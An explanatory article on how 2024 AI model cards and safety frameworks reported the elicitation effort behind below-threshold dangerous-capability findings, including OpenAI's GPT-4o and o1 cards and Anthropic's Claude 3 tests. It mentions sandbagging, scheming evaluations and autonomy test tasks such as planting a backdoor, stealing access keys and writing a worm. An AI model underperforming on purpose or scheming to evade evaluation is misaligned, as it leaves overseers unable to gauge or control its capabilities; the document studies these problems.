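# What 2024 AI model cards said about the effort behind "below-threshold" capability findings

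## What is a below-threshold claim, and why does it depend on elicitation?

A model card, which OpenAI calls a system card, is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report the model's capabilities and limits and how the developer tested it for safety. Developers often add to it later in addenda and separate evaluation reports, and the word "card" loosely covers those too. By 2024, the largest developers' cards included dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as assisting with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or acting on its own for long periods. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all published documents that year reporting that their new models fell short of the dangerous levels.

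A below-threshold claim is a negative result, so its value depends on how hard the testers tried to get a positive one. A model that fails a hacking exercise when given one try and no means of running code might pass with a command line and fifty tries. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score it would get with better elicitation.

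### What the finding permitted

The thresholds came from safety policies that the companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic (2023) published the first in September of that year, defining AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modeled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. Each level pairs a degree of capability with a set of safeguards. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2, where the safeguards included publishing model cards and training models to refuse harmful requests. An ASL-3 model would need much stronger protection against theft, and expert adversarial testing before release.

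Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 included elicitation. A model counted as ASL-3 if it could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of replicating itself, either immediately or after extra work costing less than 1% of what it cost to train. Anthropic defined this extra work as the best elicitation techniques it knew of at the time. So a model that failed every test as it stood still counted as ASL-3 if additional training within that budget would have let it pass.

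Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the revision that took effect on 15 October 2024, defined Capability Thresholds as levels, fixed in advance, at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

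Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company would rate each model low, medium, high or critical for cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would rate models both before and after safety training and other safeguards (pre-mitigation and post-mitigation), and could deploy only those with a post-mitigation score of medium or below. A medium score is therefore below-threshold, even though in cybersecurity it covered a model that more than halved the time skilled operators needed for key tasks in an attack.

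Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which it aimed to have working by early 2025, so the framework was still partly a plan during 2024. It defines Critical Capability Levels, each the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm along some path. Whatever a model could do after reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding counted toward these levels. Early warning evaluations were meant to raise an alert while a model was still three months of fine-tuning progress, or a sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms), away from a level. Such a margin between the score that triggers action and the level thought dangerous is called a safety buffer. Anthropic called the dangerous capability itself the red line, and used yellow line for the test score past which it could no longer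 rule that capability out.

A below-threshold claim, then, is a developer's statement that a model has not reached the level at which its framework demands stronger safeguards. The practical consequence is that the company may release the model under the safeguards it already has. If weak testing produced the claim, the mistake carries straight through to the release. (All three companies have since replaced these versions. Google DeepMind (2025) issued its second in February 2025, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* covers OpenAI's new text, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.1 by April 2026.)

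### The levers

METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, wanted elicitation to produce a score that represents what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work on it. Some of that work changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the rest changes only how people use the model.

The easiest thing to change is the prompt. A tester can place solved examples before the question, supply facts the model lacks (such as today's date or how its tools work), or ask it to reason step by step before it answers. METR treats step-by-step reasoning as part of the bare minimum. The gains vary a good deal. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo answered 78% of a set of medical licensing questions correctly with no solved examples and 81% with five, while GPT-4o scored 89% either way.

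Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. For its hacking tests, OpenAI gave GPT-4o the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system for security work, and let it run commands, read the results and debug. One reason OpenAI gave for GPT-4o's failures was that it sometimes printed large files that filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A scaffold that truncated long outputs might have prevented some of these failures. METR lists too little truncation among the tooling problems that cause models to fail tasks.

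Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on chosen examples. METR describes models that do part of a job and then suggest that somebody else complete it. Fine-tuning on a modest set of examples of completed jobs should remove this behavior. Without this training, a tester would record repeated failures that have little to do with ability.

Refusals cause a similar problem. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on questions about them even if it could answer them correctly. Developers can avoid this by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI did this for biology, randomly assigning experts and novices to work with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research-only GPT-4o that answered risky questions directly.

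An evaluation's result also depends on the number of attempts. Under pass@n, a task counts as solved if any of *n* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a model with a 5% chance on one attempt has a 40% chance with ten and more than 99% with a hundred. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may make the same mistake each time, and pass@n overstates what users can achieve if they cannot tell which attempt is good. A programmer can check by running the code, but someone following a laboratory protocol may get no such signal until it is too late. For such cases, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for developers, allows a weaker technique such as best-of-n, where the system generates *n* answers and submits only the one that a selection method prefers.

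The last factor is the limits on a test: how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each run may use, how many steps each run may take, and how long staff work on the test. OpenAI stopped GPT-4o's hacking attempts after 30 rounds of tool use. In its evaluation protocol, METR recommends a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a human to do the task. Staff time is probably the scarcest of these resources. METR hopes that a small, experienced team can reach its recommended level of elicitation within a month once it is set up, and warns that finding and correcting failures by hand takes a lot of labor.

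Testers can't pursue every method of elicitation to its limit, so METR's guidelines focus on which failures deserve more work. A spurious failure has an easy fix and does not reflect a limit of the model. Examples include a refusal, a formatting error or a broken tool. Testers should correct all of these, even during the final test, by repairing the run or counting it as a success. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a hard technical idea, has no obvious fix. Testers should try to reduce real failures using a separate set of practice tasks, then leave any that remain in the final test uncorrected. METR also recognizes a class in between, where a fix helps on one kind of task and hurts on another. It said that its guidance rested on experience and informed guesses, and that it had not confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as described. Testers who misclassify failures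 can hide real limits or leave easy fixes undone.

### Why success and failure weigh differently

A model that writes a working exploit once has the capability, however often it fails later. Testers do have to check that the success is real. The automatic grader passed a few of GPT-4o's runs on autonomy tasks, but when OpenAI's staff read them, they found that the model had set up a web server of the right form and ignored the requirement that the server use a language model. Memorized solutions can also make a model look more capable than it is.

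A failure shows only that this model, with these tools, prompts and limits, did not do the task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the stronger claim that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been optimal. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim reported without its elicitation set-up is really a claim about a testing configuration.

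Repeating the test does not solve this problem. GPT-4o scored zero across 100 trials on OpenAI's autonomous replication tasks. If those trials were independent and equally likely to succeed, that result would put the true success rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to GPT-4o with the tooling OpenAI supplied. The trials did not measure how often the model would succeed with a better scaffold.

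A model's failures can still be useful evidence. METR said that if a model went through its whole protocol and could only handle tasks that take people less than about an hour, then keeping, using or releasing it seemed unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The reasoning is that if a model scores very low after a serious effort, its true ability would have to be far above its measured ability to be dangerous. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) makes a compatible recommendation, that policymakers read results as lower bounds and keep conservative margins. Applying either approach requires some idea of how serious the effort was.

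How much effort testers made, how good that effort was, and how much of it they reported are separate questions. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-4o for scheming (gaming its overseers to achieve a goal), used basic agents, and a note in OpenAI's card describes the elicitation effort as modest, so readers know to discount the result. A team could also make a large effort of poor quality, such as spending months tuning a scaffold to its practice tasks and finding that the gains vanish on the real test. METR judges quality by whether another team could rapidly and predictably do better. And a developer might do excellent work but publish only one sentence about it. OpenAI wrote that it had tried a variety of methods on GPT-4o, "including custom training where relevant", which could describe either a thorough program or a perfunctory one. Thin reporting isn't evidence of thin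 testing, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the testing was thorough. For that reason, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers document the elicitation process and submit it, with transcripts of individual runs, to independent review.

### How much effort is enough

Evaluators can always find another way to improve a model's score, so "as much as possible" cannot be the standard for elicitation effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes matching the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that how much effort is enough remains an open question. The answer has to depend on who the bad actor is and what they have access to.

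Someone who reaches the model only through the developer's guarded service can write clever prompts and build their own scaffolding, but the refusals and filters stay on, and they can fine-tune the model only if the developer sells that service. Even so, METR points out that when a company deploys a model widely, many users will try many different approaches, and it is hard to put a limit on what they might find.

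A thief who has copied a model's weights can run it without filters and train away its refusals, so testing only the public, safety-trained version would reveal almost nothing about this risk. Anthropic's 2024 policy therefore directed testers to assume that theft and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) were possible, to test models without safety training, and to account for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. It assumed the attacker was a moderately resourced group without large custom infrastructure or confidential information, and it included some margin for the months after testing.

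Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can do what a thief could do with stolen weights, and with no time limit. The developer cannot recall the model if someone invents a better elicitation technique two years later. METR recommends that a company considering open release adjust its test scores upward to account for the fine-tuning that others might do. The same score can therefore support offering a model through a guarded service but not publishing its weights.

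All of this assumes that the danger lies in what people can get a model to do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* adds that a misaligned system, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, might use abilities that no human tester had found. Such a system might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests fine-tuning on demonstrations of success as partial protection, but acknowledges that this can fail when the demonstrations are poorly suited to the model.

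### The 2024 documents

The main documents on particular models were Google's report on Gemini 1.5 (first published in February), Anthropic's Claude 3 model card (March) and its Claude 3.5 addenda (June and October), Meta's Llama 3 paper (July), and OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4o (August), o1-preview (September) and o1 (December). Three statements from that year show the form the claim took under each framework:

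- 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind (2024), announcing its framework, wrote that the severe risks it addressed were beyond the reach of present-day models.
- 8 August 2024: OpenAI, in the GPT-4o card, rated the model medium overall, on the strength of a borderline medium for persuasion, and low in the other categories.
- 15 October 2024: Anthropic, in its revised policy, wrote that the ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate for all of its current models.

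## What did OpenAI say about elicitation in its 2024 system cards?

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 without a system card. In the announcement, OpenAI reported that the model did not score above medium in any of the Preparedness Framework's four categories. It described elicitation in one sentence, writing that it had tested versions of the model from before and after safety mitigations, "using custom fine-tuning and prompts, to better elicit model capabilities". The announcement included no scores or ratings by category. OpenAI published those in the system card on 8 August, twelve weeks after the release.

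The mention of fine-tuning was a change from a year earlier, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* explicitly put custom fine-tuning out of scope. The card focused on an early version of GPT-4 trained to follow instructions and the version OpenAI launched.

For a dangerous-capability test, a developer can fine-tune a model to remove refusals, so that it gives whatever answer it already has, or to make it better at the dangerous task. A developer that has only removed refusals can truthfully report that it used custom fine-tuning, and much of the later argument about OpenAI's testing is about this ambiguity.

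### GPT-4o's tests and scores

The August card has far more about the tests than about the elicitation. The table shows what OpenAI disclosed, with a dash where it gave no details.

| Category and rating | Test | Model version and tools | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: low | 172 hacking puzzles | Kali Linux tools, up to 30 rounds of use; version — | 10 per puzzle | Solved 19% at high-school level, 0% at collegiate, 1% at professional |
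| Biological threats: low | Experts and novices answering questions with help | GPT-4o, and a research-only version that did not refuse | — | Pass rates in a chart |
| | Questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | — | Consensus of 10 answers | 69% |
| Persuasion: medium (text), low (voice) | Effect on people's political opinions | — | — | Text beat professional writers in 3 of 12 comparisons; voice was weaker than humans |
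| Autonomy: low | Replication tasks | "Relevant tooling"; version — | 100 trials | 0% |
| | OpenAI's coding interview for researchers | — | 100 per problem | 95% |
| | OpenAI's multiple-choice interview | — | Consensus of 32 answers | 61% |
| | SWE-bench Verified (477 real software problems) | Best available post-training and public scaffolds | 1 per problem | 19% |
| | Machine learning engineering tasks from METR | — | 10 trials | 0 successes |

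The hacking puzzles were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. Ten attempts per puzzle is a fairly generous allowance, and solving almost nothing above high-school level is real evidence of weakness. A count of the reasons for failure would help most in judging that evidence, but OpenAI did not report one. It wrote that, besides overfilling its context window, GPT-4o often stuck with a strategy that had not worked, missed a key insight or carried out its plan badly. By METR's definitions, an overfilled context window is a spurious failure and a missed insight is probably a real one. Sticking with a bad strategy could be either, since a scaffold can prompt a model to start again. A small repair to the scaffold might have raised the scores a good deal if overfilled windows caused half of the failures, but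 would have made little difference if they caused one in fifty.

In biology, refusals could not lower the scores of people who used the research-only version, but OpenAI did not say that it had also trained this version on biology. OpenAI wrote the questions with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and they covered every stage from the idea for a weapon to its release. The text around the chart of pass rates does not state how many people took part or how much they had practiced with the model before the test.

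GPT-4o's 69% on tacit knowledge (practical laboratory know-how that is rarely written down) is hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no human score for comparison. OpenAI (2025) included human scores in the February 2025 card for GPT-4.5, a later and larger model. On a test of the same name, a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. If the questions were the same, GPT-4o had outscored most of the individual experts, yet OpenAI rated it low. GPT-4.5 scored 72% and was rated medium. The two ratings are compatible because they also rested on other tests, but GPT-4o's low rating must have depended heavily on the trial with human participants, whose set-up is less well documented than that of the tacit knowledge test.

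Persuasion is the only category for which OpenAI mentioned preregistered thresholds. It compared articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o against articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive on average, but it was more persuasive in three of the twelve comparisons, which put it just above the threshold for a medium rating. For voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and found that GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. OpenAI did not describe how it had prompted the model to be persuasive, or say whether it had tried several prompts and kept the best. Because a medium rating still permitted release, the important unknown after these tests is how far better prompting could have moved the model toward a high rating.

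The autonomy tests show how much the number of attempts matters. The 95% on the coding interview allowed 100 attempts per problem, so a model with a 3% chance of success on each independent attempt could reach it. The 19% on SWE-bench Verified came from a single attempt per problem. OpenAI explained in the later card that a programmer fixing a bug can't see the hidden tests that will judge the fix, so a model shouldn't benefit from them through repeated attempts.

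That 19% is also the only GPT-4o score for which OpenAI claimed to have used the best methods then available. But in February 2025, OpenAI reported that two versions of GPT-4.5 had scored 35% and 38%, again with one attempt at each of 477 problems. It described this as an uplift of 2 to 7 points over GPT-4o, so GPT-4o must by then have been scoring about 31% or higher. OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime, and it did not separate the effect of the updates from that of better scaffolding. Whatever the cause, the August figure was at least 12 points too low as a measure of what "GPT-4o" could do less than seven months later.

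More than 100 outside red teamers, who probe a model for harmful behavior, had access to versions of GPT-4o starting in early March 2024. METR and Apollo Research assessed the model only after its text version was public. METR ran a simple agent on 86 tasks and found no significant increase in capability over GPT-4. OpenAI referred readers to METR's own report for details of METR's elicitation attempts and failure analysis.

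OpenAI published nothing comparable about its own attempts. The card does not specify how many examples OpenAI used for custom training, where they came from, how long the training lasted, or which categories OpenAI considered it "relevant" to. OpenAI also didn't disclose how many people worked on elicitation, how long they spent, or how many tokens each run could use, and it described what the model did in the failed runs in only a few sentences. The card shows roughly what kind of test GPT-4o failed, but not whether OpenAI stopped improving the set-up because the scores had leveled off or because it ran out of time.

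### One week in May

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that testers had compressed the evaluations of GPT-4o into a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Three anonymous sources familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

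OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams, and said that OpenAI would allow more time in future. A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the evaluations had taken one week. He said that this was enough to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. He also said that the team had held dry runs in the weeks before and had human evaluators in several cities ready to start, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, he said, the team had agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

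With that much preparation, a week is probably long enough to run a fixed set of tests. Elicitation takes longer because someone has to read the failed runs, fix the scaffold or retrain the model, and test again, often over several rounds. METR hoped that an experienced team could reach its recommended level in a month. OpenAI may have done much of this work on earlier versions, since it reported testing GPT-4o throughout training and before launch. The Post also reported that the employees had expected the model to pass, and none of its sources claimed that the ratings were wrong. Still, the episode shows how much a card can leave out, since OpenAI did not mention the one-week limit in August, even though it was already public.

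### o1-preview and o1

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024. Both work through a problem in a long, hidden chain of thought before they answer, and they benefit more from extra computing time than GPT-4o did. The amount of thinking a tester allows such models is a form of elicitation, so a system card that doesn't disclose the token budget leaves out more about the test than it would have for earlier models.

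*OpenAI o1*, a forum post about the models' launch, quotes OpenAI's statement that METR "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities of the models" while it had access to them. The post also quotes Apollo Research's judgment that o1-preview had the basic capabilities for simple scheming when its situation gave it a reason to scheme. A month earlier, Apollo had thought it unlikely that GPT-4o was capable of catastrophic scheming. OpenAI's own autonomy rating for o1-preview was below medium, since its *o3-mini System Card* (January 2025) identifies o3-mini as its first model to reach medium in that category.

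The full o1 followed in December, rated medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI now explained more fully that it wanted to test models that represented the "worst known case" before mitigations, using custom post-training, scaffolding and prompting.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), did not believe the results. On the autonomy tests, o1 looked no better than o1-preview, and sometimes worse. Its cybersecurity scores seemed to him too low to be the model's best. It had barely improved on persuasion or on radiological and nuclear questions, and the only jump that interested him was on acquiring materials for a biological attack. OpenAI later included o1 as a comparison in the GPT-4.5 card. There, o1 scored about 24% on finding the error in a laboratory protocol,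 against 42% for the median expert. In machine learning competitions, using an agent called AIDE, it reached at least a bronze medal 11% of the time.

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that OpenAI had run the Preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved before training was complete, which did not follow instructions as well. He said the o1 available to users was better than o1-preview in every meaningful way. He put this down to the pace of progress, which required OpenAI to write cards more often, and added that the tests were meant more to certify that models were not dangerous than to show off what they could do.

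On this account, the tests behind o1's risk ratings did not use the released model. The difference would also tend to make the tests understate capability, because an agent that follows instructions poorly will misuse its tools and return answers in the wrong format, which are typical spurious failures. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which results applied to the released o1 and which to o1 pro, a more powerful version that launched alongside it, but had received no substantive reply when he published two days later. He suspected that o1 deserved a medium risk rating in more categories, though a high would have surprised him. His title claims more than Roon's remarks support, since Roon was discussing the Preparedness tests and some of the benchmarks, and the card covers much more than those.

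Testing an older checkpoint can be reasonable if the model is far enough below the threshold that later gains wouldn't take it over, but the developer needs to show that those gains were small. OpenAI made that claim in April 2025, in response to a Financial Times report on its testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarizes that report, a former technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That is hard to reconcile with what Roon had written about o1.

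### A lower bound beside a firm rating

In the December card, OpenAI wrote that its Preparedness evaluations "should still be seen as a lower bound for potential risks". It said that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, new kinds of interaction or different scaffolding could bring out behavior that neither OpenAI nor its outside testers had seen. For tests with human participants, it added that weeks or months of using a model might have effects that its studies would miss. The GPT-4o card, published four months earlier, had no such warning in its dangerous-capability section.

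OpenAI was right to include the warning, but it is hard to reconcile with the rating. To release o1, OpenAI had to conclude that the model's risk was no higher than medium, and a lower bound supports only the conclusion that the model is at least as capable as its scores. Mowshowitz pointed out that deciding whether a model is safe takes an upper bound. OpenAI therefore also had to assume that the elicitation gap was smaller than the distance between the scores and the next threshold. Stating that assumption in numbers would require a score that corresponds to the threshold and an estimate of how much further elicitation would raise the scores. OpenAI published neither for o1, though it may have had good private grounds for both.

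An elicitation gap matters more when a model is close to the threshold. GPT-4o scored zero in 100 trials on replication, so testing could have missed a fair amount of capability without changing the finding. o1 seems to have been closer to the threshold. Within two months, OpenAI had rated o3-mini medium on autonomy because of its better coding and research engineering. Yet in the GPT-4.5 card, o1 and o3-mini have the same score in the machine learning competitions and very similar scores on the multiple-choice interview. The two models evidently differed on other tests, but when models this similar fall on opposite sides of a threshold, a moderate elicitation gap could change a model's rating. METR attributed about 70% of the failures it observed in o1 to likely spurious causes.

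OpenAI responded to this uncertainty by releasing models step by step and watching how people used them. That can work for a model that runs on OpenAI's own computers, where the company can add filters or suspend accounts when it discovers something new. This approach also means that the public does some of the elicitation after OpenAI has decided to release the model.

### Steven Adler and the missing fine-tuned versions

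The most pointed criticism came from Adler (2025), whose *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* drew on his time at OpenAI and a review of what AI companies had published. Adler wrote that, of those companies, only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions of its models, meaning versions trained to be as good as possible at one dangerous thing, such as designing a new bioweapon. He called this commitment "truly laudable and great" but could not find good evidence that OpenAI was keeping it. He also thought that companies that skipped such tests were underestimating the risks.

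The Financial Times reported on the same complaint in April 2025, and Goldbach (2025) reproduced part of the article on his blog. The newspaper found that OpenAI had never reported how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score after fine-tuning. "If it is not following through on this commitment, the public deserves to know," Adler told the paper. People familiar with such tests pointed to the cost of outside experts, specially made datasets, engineers and computing power.

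GPT-4o is a partial exception. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini mentions a fine-tuned GPT-4o that could solve a specific biological task, so OpenAI apparently did train GPT-4o on at least one dangerous task. This information appeared only in the o3-mini report, published months after GPT-4o's, and that report did not give o3-mini's performance after the same training.

OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning, and that it was confident in its methods and open about them. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The point about recipes is fair, since two competent teams could fine-tune the same model on different data and get different scores. That is a reason to publish the data, the amount of training and the result, so that others can see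 the developer's choices, but it doesn't explain why o1 had no fine-tuned score.

Readers of Adler's post disagreed about how much such tests could show. One pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on release day, because users keep inventing better scaffolds afterward. Someone agreed in reply, but added that companies sometimes already have a specialized version in-house and don't seem to test even that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on the first dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled warning then that the effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it, and said his colleagues had assured him that it would.

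### What OpenAI reported in 2025

The GPT-4.5 card of February 2025 is better than its predecessors on several of these points. OpenAI ran a final set of automated tests on the launched model, which addressed the problem that had undermined the o1 results. It reported that it ran each hacking challenge 16 times and counted a challenge as solved if one of 12 attempts succeeded. It also gave confidence intervals for single-attempt scores and stated that agents had 24 hours in the machine learning competitions. With 12 attempts, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of the high-school challenges, 16% of the collegiate ones and 2% of the professional ones.

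The new detail also showed how much scores depended on which version of the model was tested. On long questions about biological threats, GPT-4.5 scored as high as 59% on one stage before mitigations, but zero on every stage afterward because it refused to answer. From the second set of scores alone, readers would have learned nothing about what the model knew. On tasks related to fraud and acquiring resources, the finished version did better, scoring 40% compared with 25% before mitigations. Testing a version without safety training therefore doesn't always show the model's best performance, since later training can also make it better at using tools. OpenAI ran these tasks with a simple harness it had written for o1, and did not estimate how much this lowered GPT-4.5's scores.

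OpenAI listed "custom training where relevant" among its methods for GPT-4o, but for GPT-4.5 it listed "custom scaffolding and prompting where relevant" and no longer mentioned fine-tuning. GPT-4.5 was weaker than OpenAI's reasoning models on most of the tests, so there was less reason to put much effort into testing it. But two months after the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, and *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported Adler's criticism that the new text no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Adler welcomed the update overall but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

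OpenAI did carry out this kind of test in August 2025, for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how they trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology they trained it on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and for cybersecurity they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges. Even after this training, it performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below high in both areas, and this result contributed to the decision to release the weights. The finding is much more informative than the negative findings of 2024, because the testers tried what a determined attacker would try and reported how far they got. However, it relies on a comparison with o3, so any doubt about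 how thoroughly OpenAI had tested o3 also applies to the gpt-oss result.

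## What did Anthropic say about elicitation in 2024?

Anthropic was more open than OpenAI about the weaknesses of its elicitation. From March 2024 onward, it publicly admitted that its tests might have understated what its models could do, while concluding that those models belonged at ASL-2. It was less consistent about the size of the shortfall.

In 2024, Anthropic published the Claude 3 model card, two addenda for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a May report on tests of Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model. In October it reviewed its own compliance and rewrote its policy.

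### The Claude 3 model card

The tests in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) covered only Opus, and Anthropic applied the result to the two smaller models. Testers used a "lower-refusal" version of Opus with a context window of 200,000 tokens. They tested in several rounds, using versions from earlier in training and one very close to the released model, and improved their elicitation between rounds. That counts in Anthropic's favor, but the card doesn't report how many rounds there were or how much scores rose between them, which would have shown whether the gains were leveling off.

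| Area | Test | Bar for concern | Result for Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Five tasks in custom environments, with any relevant tools | Passing at least half the tasks, with a success rate of at least one in ten on each | Failed at least three of the five |
| Biology, with people | People below expert level answered advanced questions relevant to bioweapons | Accuracy more than 25% higher than with Google alone | "Minor uplift" without safeguards, none with them |
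| Biology, automated | Multiple-choice questions on harmful knowledge; questions on designing viruses | A 25% jump over Claude 2.1 on either set | Below the bar |
| Cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting advanced vulnerabilities in code | Success at least one time in five in two of six classes, and experts impressed by the transcripts | 30% on one task; experts not concerned |

Anthropic tested Opus's autonomy on small tasks that could each form part of a serious crime. Opus had to hide a backdoor in Flask, a widely used web framework, and fine-tune an open model to misbehave when its input contained a secret phrase. It also had to steal users' access keys from a service resembling Anthropic's own, and set up a fake copy of that service to capture more keys. The last task was to write a simple worm, driven by a language model, that could spread across undefended machines.

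Sometimes Anthropic used an easier version of a task. For the fine-tuning task, it supplied a machine with graphics processors already attached and let Opus work on a smaller model. This saves effort without weakening a negative finding, because a model that fails the easy version would almost certainly fail the full one. But passing the easy version doesn't show that a model could pass the full one. Opus passed a simplified copycat task that left out registering a misspelled domain name and running the service there, and the card gives no result for the full task.

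Anthropic also ran fewer than ten attempts on tasks where Opus repeatedly made no meaningful progress. One success in ten counted as a pass, so each skipped attempt removed a chance to pass. The effect is probably small for those tasks, but the card doesn't list which ones had fewer attempts.

Opus made partial progress on the fine-tuning task. It set up the open model and trained a smaller one on data it had generated, but then failed to fix errors in training across several processors. Anthropic attributed most failures on the autonomy tasks to a lack of persistence and creative problem-solving, hallucinations, an inability to debug errors, and simple mistakes. Some of these look like real limits, but a lack of persistence may not be, since METR expects modest fine-tuning to correct it. Anthropic did not say how many failures each cause accounted for or describe any fine-tuning for these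 tasks.

Without hints, Opus made no meaningful progress on any of the cybersecurity tests and tended to cycle through generic exploits. With detailed hints about the structure of the exploit, it often wrote a script that needed only a few corrections to work. Anthropic's advisers set aside the 30% score partly because Opus had needed substantial hints to get it. That is reasonable if attackers are novices, but an expert could supply similar hints. Anthropic wrote that better prompting and fine-tuning might solve some of the failures.

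The biology results contain the clearest evidence of weak elicitation. Opus scored higher than the older Claude 2.1 on a new multiple-choice test, but lower on experimental tests of biological design and on two of four ordinary medical and biological question sets. Because Opus was a much stronger model generally, Anthropic inferred that it might have under-elicited Opus's capabilities. This matters especially because one of the biology thresholds was a 25% jump over Claude 2.1. Weak elicitation of Opus would shrink the measured jump and make the new model look safer.

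In the human trial, participants who used Opus without safeguards were slightly more accurate and took less time than those who used only internet search. Anthropic did not publish how many people took part, what they scored or how much practice they had with the model.

Anthropic concluded that it had found "no indicators of catastrophic risk", but acknowledged that the results did not comprehensively rule out risk. It expected that more time and research would improve elicitation on both the autonomy tasks and the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. It said it had built extra margin into its thresholds to allow for that improvement, so its case depended on that margin.

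### The yellow line for autonomy

The May 2024 evaluations report on Claude 3 Opus restated the autonomy bar as a yellow line. Each of the five tasks was based on work that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Opus passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the yellow line if it passed at least 50% of the tasks, which meant at least three of the five.

The rule requires very little reliability on each task, which makes some allowance for weak elicitation. A model that succeeds once in ten tries might succeed much more often with a better scaffold, and counting the single success partly accounts for that. The rule makes no such allowance when a model never succeeds at a task, even if one easily repaired fault caused all ten failures.

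A dispute followed over whether the yellow line was low enough. Anthropic's 2023 policy had defined the ASL-3 level of autonomy itself as a 50% success rate on tasks listed in an appendix. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an October 2024 forum post about the revised Responsible Scaling Policy, originally accused Anthropic of relabeling that threshold as a mere warning line. The post withdrew the accusation after a commenter noted that the appendix described its five tasks as examples and placeholders. The commenter read the red line as a success rate above 50% across the whole class of such tasks, of which the five were only a sample.

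The commenter still considered the test a poor yellow line. Its tasks were sampled from the class that defines the danger, so they were no easier than that class, and the test might not give a warning before a model reached the red line. The one-in-ten rule could provide the missing margin, but Anthropic had not shown that it did. This matters for elicitation because Anthropic was relying on the gap between its test thresholds and real danger to cover capabilities its testers had failed to elicit.

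### A 30% chance in three months

Anthropic was more candid about elicitation in the May report than in the model card. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the report: "We expect we have substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". Anthropic added that general and task-specific fine-tuning, along with better prompting and scaffolding, could make the model quite substantially more capable.

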